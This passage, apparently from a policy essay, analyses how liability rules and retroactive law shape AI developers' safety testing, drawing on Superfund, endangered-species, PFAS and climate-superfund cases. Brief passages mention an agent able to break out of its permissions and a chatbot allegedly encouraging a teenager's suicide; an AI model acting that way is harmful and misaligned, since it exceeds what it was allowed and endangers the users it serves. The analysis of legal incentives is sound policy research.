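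The formula above assumes that the company pays for any disaster the law reaches, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the safeguard is worth more to the company. Suppose it lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, and a court would accept it as reasonable care. A company that buys it then also avoids liability for the remaining 2% risk. The safeguard is therefore worth buying once q exceeds about 13%, instead of 40%.

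Liability can justify only so much spending on safety, as another of his examples shows. A company worth $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and halves the risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He writes that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive programmes, but the arithmetic supports this only for the advanced one. With the basic programme, the company spends $10 million and keeps a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for an average total of $60 million. The advanced programme costs $50 million and, if courts accept it as reasonable care, removes the company's liability. But even a company that did nothing would lose only $100 million on average, so the $200 million programme would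 cost more than it could save in expected liability. For everyone else, the comprehensive programme is worth the money, since it avoids $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. A company would buy it only if its managers feared ruin more than the averages suggest, or if a regulator required it.

### Should legislators make later law reach back?

If a low q discourages care, legislators could raise it by routinely applying new rules to old conduct. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, made the best-known argument for something close to this. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about what government will do resembles other business uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it more efficiently than government relief for those a change hurts. According to Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, the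 article overturned the conventional wisdom of the time and implied that full retroactivity might be warranted when the new rule is a good one.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares relief from new regulation to compensation for flood damage. If the government compensates owners for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Likewise, if manufacturers expect an exemption or compensation whenever the state restricts a harmful product, they make too much of what may turn out to be harmful. Suppose a product has been dangerous from the start but regulators find out only after ten years. If new laws are always prospective, the manufacturer considers only the harm after year ten. If it expects to pay for the first ten years as well, it considers all the harm from the outset. Even without knowing whether a product is dangerous, it then makes less of one that is more likely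 to be, and it has a reason to investigate.

Kaplow argues that retroactive liability can deter companies because they expect such laws and act accordingly. The Supreme Court expressed doubts about this deterrent effect in the black lung case.

Kaplow limits the argument to dangers that were there all along. If a product becomes harmful only because the world around it changed, holding its maker liable for earlier years would discourage production that hurt nobody. The argument therefore covers an agent that could always break out of its permissions, but not one that becomes a hazard in 2029 because hospitals install equipment it happens to disrupt. The argument also assumes that the later rule is sound and that companies see it coming. In 2003 he attributed some of the broader readings of his 1986 article to his own occasional "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

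His Harvard colleague Steven Shavell took a different view of exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008). He considers a factory that installed the smoke scrubber the rules required five years ago. A new type is now cheaper and removes more smoke, so a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to replace a scrubber it already has, and society would gain only the difference between the two. If that difference is worth less than the cost of switching, the law should exempt the old factory, which lawyers call grandfathering. Courts do something similar in negligence cases without using the word. If a refinery has an older safety device and a slightly better one came out last year, a court probably won't call the refinery careless for keeping what it had, but it would find fault with a refinery built last year with the older device.

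Kaplow worries that companies expecting an exemption from new rules will prepare too little. Shavell replies that this applies to strict liability, where a company decides for itself how much care to take, whereas if a regulation dictates which scrubber a factory installs, the prospect of an exemption can't distort that choice. He concedes that his reply fails for decisions that regulators don't control.

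That concession matters a lot for AI because US developers chose nearly all their own safeguards until 2025, so Kaplow's concern applies to most of what they did. But Shavell's point about cost still holds, because retraining an old model might cost more than the extra safety is worth. The two positions are compatible if a developer pays for the harm its old model does and decides whether retraining is cheaper. Shavell makes the same point about strict liability, under which nobody needs to work out who deserves an exemption.

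He also limits exemptions to precautions that last. A scrubber works for years, but the cost of inspecting a tank for leaks next month does not depend on how often it was inspected last year. Training a model is like installing a scrubber, while monitoring its use and keeping and reading the logs are like inspecting the tank. By his argument, then, new rules on monitoring and logs should apply to legacy models immediately.

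Exemptions can also last longer than is justified. Shavell criticises the Clean Air Act of 1970 for exempting older power plants with no time limit. Owners keep the exemption when they carry out routine maintenance but can lose it if they make a major modification that raises emissions, and they have fought the government in court over which kind of work they did. California's rule on substantial updates to legacy models could lead to similar disputes. Existing companies also favour exemptions out of self-interest, which Shavell suspects is partly why there are so many.

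### When nobody knows how much care is enough

We have assumed so far that a company knows what reasonable care means and doubts only whether the law will apply, but often it doesn't know the standard either. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1984) shows that such uncertainty can make companies take too much care as well as too little.

An invented example shows both. A developer can test an agent for four, six or eight weeks, at $1 million a week. Longer testing lowers the average harm, and six weeks is best for society as a whole. If a court finds that the testing was too short, the developer pays for all the harm. The percentages are the chances that a court finds this.

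| Weeks of testing | Average harm | Testing plus harm | Developer's cost if courts roughly agree | Developer's cost if courts are scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12m | $16m | $13.6m (80%) | $8.8m (40%) |
| 6 | $9m | $15m | $9.6m (40%) | $9.2m (35%) |
| 8 | $8m | $16m | $8.4m (5%) | $10.4m (30%) |

When courts roughly agree, two more weeks of testing nearly guarantee that the developer will win its case, so it tests for eight weeks, which is longer than is useful. When verdicts are largely unpredictable, extra weeks hardly improve its chances, so it stops after four.

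Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give the general condition for when a company takes too little care. Let L be the expected harm and F the chance of losing in court, and let L′ and F′ be how much each rises when the company takes slightly more risk. The company takes less than the best level of care if, at that level, (1 − F) × L′ is greater than F′ × L. The left side is the extra harm it expects not to pay for, and the right side is the extra damages it expects to pay because it is more likely to lose. If the two sides are equal, the company chooses the best level.

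Whether legal uncertainty makes a company too careful depends on which harm it must pay for if it loses in court. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) sets out the objection by the scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, using the example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose ten feet is a sensible height, but a court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner pays only for damage from balls that the extra foot would have stopped, that damage costs less than the extra foot, so the owner still builds ten. Under this rule, uncertainty can lead to too little care but never too much. Schwartz thinks courts probably follow the rule when they can separate out the harm that more care would have prevented, and otherwise charge for all the harm. AI cases could go either way, because it is hard to tell which break-ins two more weeks of testing would have stopped.

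Schwartz also warned that there was no evidence of how often courts get the standard wrong or how companies respond. Juries in AI cases now have little to guide them. Under California's standard negligence instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. That suggests verdicts will vary widely and companies will take too little care. Published industry practice could narrow the range of verdicts, because courts treat a failure to follow it as strong evidence of carelessness. Large companies may want that predictability. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, expect sophisticated corporations to accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

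### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company has reason to pay for a safeguard only if it knows or suspects that the danger exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage, and a $1 million test would always detect it. If the company has no record of the flaw, victims win 30% of the time. If it has the finding on file and releases the model anyway, victims nearly always win, and the jury may add punitive damages. A company that found the flaw would therefore repair the model, at a cost of $40 million.

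- Without the test, the company expects to pay 10% × 30% × $100 million = $3 million.
- With the test, it expects to pay $1 million + 10% × $40 million = $5 million.

The company skips the test. The untested model causes $10 million in harm on average, of which victims bear $7 million. Testing and repairing the model would have prevented all of the harm for $5 million.

The company repairs the model because the finding is in writing. If an engineer discovered the danger but only mentioned it in conversation, the company could expect to pay $30 million for releasing the model unrepaired, which is less than the $40 million repair. A selfish company therefore gains nothing from an unrecorded test, because it would release the model whatever the result.

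Some changes in the law reverse the choice and others that sound helpful do not:

| Change | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $5m | No |
| The state pays for the test | $3m | $4m | No |
| Courts may never see the finding | $3m | $4m | No |
| Victims of untested models win 60% of the time | $6m | $5m | Yes |
| Juries double the damages for untested models | $6m | $5m | Yes |
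| A regulator fines every untested release $3 million | $6m | $5m | Yes |

Keeping the finding out of court backfires because the company no longer needs to act on it. If it tested and found the danger, it would release the model unrepaired, as in the corridor case. Making it more expensive not to test works, and the break-even point is a 50% chance of victims winning. Cheaper repairs would also work if they cost less than $20 million, which is a reason to test early in development.

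Companies have less reason to test when repairs are imperfect, as in the first section, where the developer's agent misbehaved less often after retraining but did not stop. Suppose the repair removes half the harm, and victims of the remaining half win 90% of their cases because the company had the finding on file. Testing then costs the company $9.5 million on average, and it will not test unless victims of untested models win more than 95% of their cases. A safe harbour for harm that remains after an honest repair would bring the cost of testing back to $5 million, but that is still more than the $3 million cost of not testing. The safe harbour would therefore need to be combined with a penalty for not testing.

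### Toxic chemicals and Ford cars

Lawyers faced this problem with chemicals long before AI. Ramakrishnan draws on two articles from 1997. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* blamed manufacturers' ignorance on the rule that victims must prove the product caused their illness, since a manufacturer that never studies its product leaves them little evidence. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explained why a corporation may rationally decide that it is not in its interest "to test and disclose". She proposed that victims should no longer have to prove that the substance can cause the disease.

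Steven Shavell had reached a more hopeful result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate, and that negligence does too, provided that courts judge the decision whether to investigate as well as the precautions that followed. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about proof. Shavell, like Kaplow, assumes that a liable company pays for the harm it does, while Wagner and Berger start from victims who cannot show who or what hurt them, which is the 30% in the example.

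Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) predict in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that AI developers will tend to suppress written evidence of danger unless regulators require documentation. They quote guidance from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design problem may later implicate the company in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), about a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had exposed the fuel tank's weakness, and the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. These sources are good evidence that lawyers give such advice and that it has a basis in fact, but they don't show how many companies follow it.

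According to Ramakrishnan, companies already have a reason not to investigate, because bad findings frighten customers, and the prospect of plaintiffs using those findings gives them another. He thinks the problem is worse in AI than in cars or chemicals, where regulators can demand tests and disclosures, because AI has no comparable regime. The state frontier laws weaken his point about regulation only a little, because developers still choose the tests themselves.

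### Negligence or strict liability?

Strict liability makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, so it can reduce what the company gains from ignorance. In the example, whether it does so depends on why 70% of victims lose. If they lose because they cannot prove carelessness, strict liability raises their chances of winning well above 50% and the company tests. If they lose because they cannot prove that the model caused the damage, their chances stay at 30% and the company still skips the test.

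Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at best only partly remove companies' incentive to avoid learning about dangers, and might strengthen it. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. Evidence of causation would help plaintiffs even more than it does now, because they would have to prove nothing else.

His main example is the choice between two ways of releasing a model. A developer can run it on its own servers and sell access through an interface (an API), which can log what each customer does, or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone run a copy that the developer does not see. Victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show that the criminals used a particular model if its weights are public. Because the law requires proof of causation, it therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the release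 that is easier to misuse.

The liability rule could change whether a developer hosts a model or publishes its weights, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attack would cost its victims $500 million. With the hosted model, the attack has a 2% chance of happening and victims can trace it 80% of the time. With published weights, the chance doubles to 4%, but victims can trace it only 20% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million if it hosts the model and $4 million if it publishes the weights. Under negligence, a jury might find hosting careful in three cases out of four and publishing careless every time. The developer would then expect to pay $2 million for hosting and $4 million for publishing, so hosting becomes the cheaper choice.

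The result depends on juries disapproving of open release. Ramakrishnan himself thinks publishing a powerful model may often be good for society, for instance when defenders need it as much as attackers do. If juries agreed and excused both kinds of release equally often, open release would be cheaper again.

He also values negligence rules because lawsuits under them bring out evidence. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to dig into a company's tests, trade-offs and internal arguments, and what plaintiffs found this way has led to car recalls. A rule that did not require this proof would bring out less evidence. He does not press the point far, partly because plaintiffs who want punitive damages will look for fault anyway.

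Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that a developer is negligent only if it left out some reasonable precaution, and that no such precaution exists when a model does harm in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that a jury can find that releasing the model was itself careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was unforeseeable, and he thinks a developer that did would invite punitive damages.

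### Raine v. OpenAI

Developers sued over their chatbots have said that they tested them properly. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly after encouragement from ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court. According to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarises, chief executive Sam Altman brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day. The complaint also alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to a single week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. At least six other complaints against OpenAI, over suicides, a killing and other harms, make similar allegations.

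OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. It also said that Raine had already been mentally ill, which is relevant to causation.

The company cites its few weeks of testing as proof of reasonable care, while the family argues that such a short period shows a lack of it. The pleadings do not settle the dispute, and a jury would need the internal records to decide.

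The case only partly fits the model of the untested danger. The family alleges that testing was rushed and objections were overruled, not that a test found the danger and the company shelved the results. If those allegations are true, OpenAI would be in a better position if it had run a longer evaluation and kept full records, and it would have nothing to cite if it had run no evaluation. A cautious lawyer would learn from this complaint to fear written protests by the safety team. A company could respond by giving the team more time, or by discouraging it from putting its protests in writing.

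### The risk of having nothing on file

A company that skips tests can still be liable, because failing to test can itself be negligent and courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

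Weil emphasises that plaintiffs still have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when the defendant's own carelessness made proof difficult. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. California's supreme court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, much as a safety test both prevents harm and leaves a record. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from some kinds of serious misbehaviour by a model.

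Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (2026) that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls, which is nearly the opposite of FindLaw's advice.

Suppose a company would find testing a model worth the cost only if victims of an untested model had more than a 50% chance of winning in court. It puts that chance at 30% under today's law, but at 80% if courts came to treat a missing test as fault. It would then test if it thought that change was more than 40% likely, because the average chance would pass 50%. The 30% also rises as more developers test. Courts judge care by what was reasonable when the company acted, so at a trial in 2030 over a model released in 2026, lawyers will ask what other developers were testing for in 2026. The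 more of them test and publish that they do, the harder it becomes for a company that didn't to argue that nobody could have expected the harm.

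## What did companies do when environmental law reached back in time?

American companies have faced the prospect of later liability before. In 1980 Congress made them pay to clean up waste that many had dumped lawfully decades earlier. Landowners have anticipated wildlife protections on their forests and building plots, and since 2024 two states have tried to charge energy companies for past emissions. Economists have measured some of the responses, and lawsuits have made some of the companies' internal files public.

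### Superfund

The 1980 law is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as CERCLA, or Superfund after the clean-up fund it created. It followed a scandal at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where Hooker Chemical had buried more than 20,000 tons of chemical waste in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1953 Hooker sold the site to the local school board for one dollar, with a deed that mentioned the chemicals and passed the risk to the board. By the late 1970s chemicals were seeping into nearby homes. Danahy (2000), in *CERCLA Retroactive Liability in the Aftermath of Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, explains that the main federal law on hazardous waste applied to future conduct, so it did little about abandoned sites.

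Under Superfund, the government can clean up a site and recover the cost from four classes of people and companies:

- the current owner or operator of the site
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in
- anyone who arranged for the disposal, usually the company that produced the waste
- anyone who transported the waste there and chose the site.

Liability is strict, and it covers dumping that was legal at the time. It is also usually joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from one company and leave that company to pursue the others. In 1988 a federal judge held Hooker's parent company, Occidental, liable for the Love Canal clean-up despite the deed. But in 1994 he refused to add punitive damages, because New York State had not shown that Hooker acted with reckless disregard for other people's safety.

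Companies that had paid someone else to take their waste away found the law especially unfair. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel and the Retroactive Application of CERCLA* (Salibra, 1999) makes the case for one of them, Alcan Aluminum, where Salibra was senior counsel. Alcan had sent an emulsion of 95% water and 5% mineral oil to a disposal firm that New York State had licensed and, he writes, recommended. The firm's site became a Superfund site, and the state and federal governments sued Alcan, which faced a bill of about $5 million. Salibra argues that Alcan had paid a fair price for proper disposal and had not saved money at anyone's expense. The trial court rejected Alcan's challenge, as did a federal appeals court in 2003.

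A company can avoid paying other parties' shares of a cleanup if it shows a reasonable way to divide the harm. In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted a calculation that left two railways with 9% of the cost at a California site, based on how much land they had owned, for how long, and which chemicals had spilled there. Old leases and shipping records can therefore be very valuable to a defendant.

Congress never stated in the law that it covered past dumping, but judges inferred this, starting in 1983, from its past-tense verbs and its purpose of dealing with waste already in the ground. In 1986 a federal appeals court applied the law to Northeastern Pharmaceutical, whose plant in Verona, Missouri, had produced waste that was buried in a trench on a farm in 1971. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had learned of the drums from an anonymous tip in 1979. The company had closed by then, but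 the court held its former president and vice-president personally liable.

One district judge refused to apply Superfund to old dumping. Olin Corporation had contaminated soil and groundwater at its chemical plant in McIntosh, Alabama, and had agreed to pay for cleaning up part of the site, including waste from before 1980. When the parties submitted the agreement for approval, the judge asked, unprompted, whether Congress had the power to regulate pollution that stayed on a company's own land. Olin then argued that Congress lacked that power and that the law did not cover old dumping. The judge agreed on both points. On the second, he relied on the *Landgraf* presumption against retroactivity, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Olin Corp* (1996). By his own count, 22 federal courts had already faced the question, and none had refused to apply Superfund retroactively.

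The appeals court unanimously reversed him ten months later. Kravitch (1997), in *USA v. Olin Corporation*, held that *Landgraf* requires clear intent from Congress but not an express statement. She found that intent in the law, which covers those who owned a site "at the time of disposal" as well as its present owners. Congress had also renewed the law twice without objecting to the earlier rulings. Business Insurance's *Appeals Court Upholds Retroactive Liability* (1997) reports that reform advocates now saw legislation as their only hope. Republicans in Congress had been trying since 1993, first to abolish retroactive liability and later to narrow it, but Spence found they had achieved only small changes. The Supreme Court has never ruled on Superfund's retroactivity.

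### Buyers began to investigate

Superfund also holds current landowners liable, even if they never produced any waste. Danahy describes a family concrete business that built a plant on land once owned by a steel company and then had to pay to clean up waste it had not known about. In 1986 Congress allowed buyers who did not know of contamination to escape liability by showing that they had made "all appropriate inquiry" into the land's earlier owners and uses before the purchase.

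Congress did not say in detail how much inquiry was enough, so the property trade worked out a standard. In 1993 the standards body ASTM published one for the Phase I environmental site assessment. A consultant studies old maps, aerial photographs and government records, visits the site, interviews people who know it, and writes a report on likely contamination. If the report raises concerns, the buyer may pay for a second phase of soil and water sampling. The EPA issued formal rules in 2005 and accepted the ASTM standard as a way to meet them.

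Site assessments became a routine part of commercial property deals. The motive is unusually clear because ASTM wrote its standard expressly to help buyers qualify for the defence.

The 1986 defence protected only buyers who found no contamination, so those who found some had good reason to walk away. In 2002 Congress added a second defence for buyers who know about the contamination, so an inquiry can now protect a buyer whatever the result. To qualify, buyers must inquire before the purchase, then take reasonable steps to stop further leaks and cooperate with the clean-up.

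Most of the resulting records are private. The inquiry rules do not require the buyer to send the report to the government. A standard first-phase assessment includes no sampling, and a seller may refuse to let a buyer drill for samples because finding contamination could end the sale and oblige the seller to act on it.

Some people avoided old industrial land altogether. In an American Bankers Association survey in the early 1990s, 62.5% of community banks said they had turned down borrowers because of possible environmental liability. That figure may be too high, because the association was then lobbying for relief, which Congress granted to lenders in 1996. Hilary Sigman's *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (2010) compared cities in states with different clean-up laws. It found that joint and several liability lowered the price of industrial land and raised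 vacancy rates in central cities, while strict liability by itself had no measurable effect.

### Old insurance policies

Companies with clean-up bills often turned to their former insurers. General liability policies from the 1950s and 1960s covered damage that occurred while the policy was in force, however late the claim arrived, so a policy from 1962 could be worth millions in 1985. Companies that had thrown their policies away hired "insurance archaeologists" to search for copies.

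Insurers contested many of these claims. Since the early 1970s their standard policy had excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", and state courts disagreed about whether a slow leak could qualify. In 1993 New Jersey's supreme court denied insurers much of the benefit of the exclusion because their industry had told state regulators in 1970 that it merely clarified existing cover.

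Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon, in the RAND study *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), estimated that insurers spent $470 million on Superfund claims in 1989, 88% of it on lawyers and other dispute costs. Insurers could do little about policies they had already sold, but in the mid-1980s they began to exclude almost all pollution from new ones.

### Did companies handle waste more carefully?

No one appears to have reliably measured how much Superfund's retroactive liability alone changed the way companies handled waste. Congress also regulated new waste directly in 1976 and banned the burial of much untreated waste in 1984. Any improvement after Superfund passed in 1980 could have come from those rules.

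Researchers have had more success measuring the effects of weaker liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after its subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants whose parents gained protection from the ruling with plants whose parents did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the protected plants, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. Changes in output did not explain the rise. Superfund liability had therefore been restraining pollution to some extent. However, the study measures the effect of liability for current pollution, so it offers little evidence on whether charging companies for pollution from the 1950s makes them more careful now.

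Companies can also limit what they stand to lose by doing hazardous work through small corporations. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied industries that exposed workers to slow-acting dangers such as carcinogens. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A small company may no longer exist when its workers fall ill, or may be unable to compensate them. The researchers inferred the motive from differences between industries, not from company statements.

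### Cutting the trees first

The US Endangered Species Act gave some landowners a reason to destroy potential habitat for the species it was meant to protect. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South, and landowners may lose the right to log around trees where the birds live. Owners can lawfully avoid this risk by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough to attract the birds.

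Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether owners did this in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003). Using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, they found that the closer a plot was to known woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the timber, and the younger the trees were when cut. Daowei Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) found that landowners were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed that a colony lived within a mile.

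In the late 1990s the federal government listed the cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl, a small owl, as endangered around Tucson, Arizona, and published a map of the critical habitat it proposed. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), by John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood, compares development on land inside and outside the mapped area. Building inside the area sped up after each event likely to alarm owners, and by the paper's preferred estimate development came about a year early. Land inside the area also lost value when the map came out. The government took the owl off the list in 2006 and put it back in 2023, but the land built on in the meantime was no longer habitat.

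Neither data set records the owners' motives, so these must be inferred from where and when they acted. The inference is fairly strong in the woodpecker case, because it is hard to see why else owners would cut younger trees near the birds.

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began offering North Carolina landowners a safe harbour. If owners agreed to look after the woodpeckers already on their land, the Service promised not to impose extra restrictions when more arrived. This removed the reason to cut timber early and left protection for the existing birds as strong as before.

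### Rewards for reporting yourself

In the 1990s federal and state governments tried different ways to get companies to look for their own environmental violations. The EPA's audit policy, issued in December 1995, reduces penalties for companies that report themselves. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly, corrects it and meets several other conditions does not pay the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If it meets every condition except systematic auditing, it pays 25% of that part. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious harm, or those the company disclosed only because an inspector was about to find them.

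Starting with Oregon in 1993, about half the states went further and passed laws that made environmental audits privileged, gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or did both. The EPA opposed the privilege because it kept audit reports out of evidence. Immunity alone left the reports usable.

Use of the federal policy grew each year at first. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared these cases with those the EPA had found on its own and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was fairly minor. Self-reported cases more often concerned paperwork and less often emissions.

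Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Their 2011 follow-up study found that companies that reported themselves and promised to keep auditing went on to improve their compliance and pollution records. Companies that volunteer may be better run to begin with, so it is hard to credit the policy with all of the improvement.

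The evidence that audit privilege worked is weaker. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of manufacturing plants that found no sign that state audit laws led to more auditing or disclosure. Most of these laws were only a few years old, so some effect may have come later. Still, the result fits the calculation in the previous section, in which keeping a finding out of court gave a company no reason to test.

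### PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. 3M made one of them, PFOA, and DuPont used it at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1999 a local farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued DuPont because his cattle were dying. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 100,000 pages of company files through discovery and alerted the EPA in 2001.

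The files included DuPont's internal studies. Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff analysed 39 industry documents in *The Devil They Knew* (2023). By 1961 a DuPont toxicologist had found enlarged livers in rats given small doses, and by 1970 the company's laboratory had described one of the chemicals as highly toxic when inhaled. Around 1980 DuPont learned, but did not publish, that two of eight babies born to women who had worked with PFOA had birth defects.

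DuPont paid far more over injuries than it did for withholding evidence of risk. US law required chemical makers to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty for failing to do so and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims.

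A 1999 resignation letter from 3M supports the suspicion that fear of lawsuits discourages people from writing things down. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist, wrote that the company had told staff on the project not to put their thoughts on paper or discuss the issues by email because of how this might look in legal discovery. He complained that the instruction had stifled thinking about the problem. The letter later became part of Minnesota's lawsuit against 3M, which the company settled for $850 million in 2018. It is one unhappy employee's account and does not show how many people followed the instruction, but it is rare direct evidence of the motive.

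3M did disclose some lapses. In 2006 it paid about $1.5 million for 244 violations of chemical reporting law that it had found in an audit and reported to the EPA.

The EPA brought the two best-known PFAS chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, under Superfund in a rule that took effect on 8 July 2024. Companies can now owe clean-up costs for PFOA they released in the 1960s, when it was not on any list. Anyone who releases a pound or more of either chemical within a day must also report it. Industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule in court. In September 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, said it would keep the rule but wanted Congress to protect those who only received the chemicals, such as water utilities, from liability.

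### Charging for past emissions

Vermont adopted the Superfund model for climate change in 2024, after catastrophic floods the previous summer. WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in any state, with the money it raises going to projects such as better drains and roads. New York followed in December 2024 with a law to collect a fixed total of $75 billion over 25 years. A company has to pay if the state finds it responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions, anywhere in the world, from 2000 to 2024. It pays in proportion to its emissions, whether or not it was at fault.

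Both laws charge only for emissions up to 2024, so an energy company cannot reduce its bill by producing less oil in 2026. The laws could change its conduct only if it expects a similar charge later, as in Kaplow's argument for retroactive rules. There is no sign so far that companies have changed their output or record-keeping in response. Their visible reaction has been to sue, alongside the federal government and 22 states led by West Virginia.

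The challengers object partly to the retroactivity, which their complaint claimed violated due process, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *West Virginia v. James*. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Secures Major Legal Victory* emphasizes that producers obeyed the law throughout the period and that New York itself used and profited from the fuel.

The challengers won, but on other grounds. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, ruled that the Clean Air Act bars states from imposing liability for emissions beyond their borders. Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, report that she saw "very little daylight" between New York's law and a New York City lawsuit that an appeals court had already rejected. She also held that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs.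 She therefore did not rule on the remaining constitutional arguments, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*. A second judge blocked the law in September for similar reasons, and New York is appealing both rulings, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026).

A federal court heard challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. Much may depend on another case, *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies over climate damage. The Supreme Court heard it on 5 October 2026. Its ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims, many of which accuse oil companies of misleading the public, according to Kusnetz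 (2026) in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments, according to Drugmand (2026) in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*. The decision may not come until spring, according to Winters (2026) in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*. Lawmakers in five other states told Winters the New York rulings had limited relevance for them.

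The New York rulings suggest that a state levy on AI developers could fail for reasons unrelated to its retroactivity. If a state charged developers for harm their models had done across the country, the developers would probably argue first that the matter belonged to Congress. That argument is weaker while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and would become much stronger if Congress passed a law overriding state rules.

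### Barrels and models

Investigators could dig up Northeastern Pharmaceutical's drums of chemical waste eight years after the company buried them, whatever the company had kept in its files. But if a developer withdraws an AI model that ran only on its own servers and deletes the weights and logs, outsiders have almost nothing left to test. A retroactive AI law would therefore depend far more than Superfund does on what companies had chosen to keep.

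Published weights are more like PFAS, because they last and spread. The original developer is usually known, but other people modify the copies, and a victim may not be able to tell which copy did the damage. Hosted models cause a different problem because developers update them often. A court that wants to know how an agent behaved in March 2026 needs the version that was running that month, with the instructions and tools it had then.

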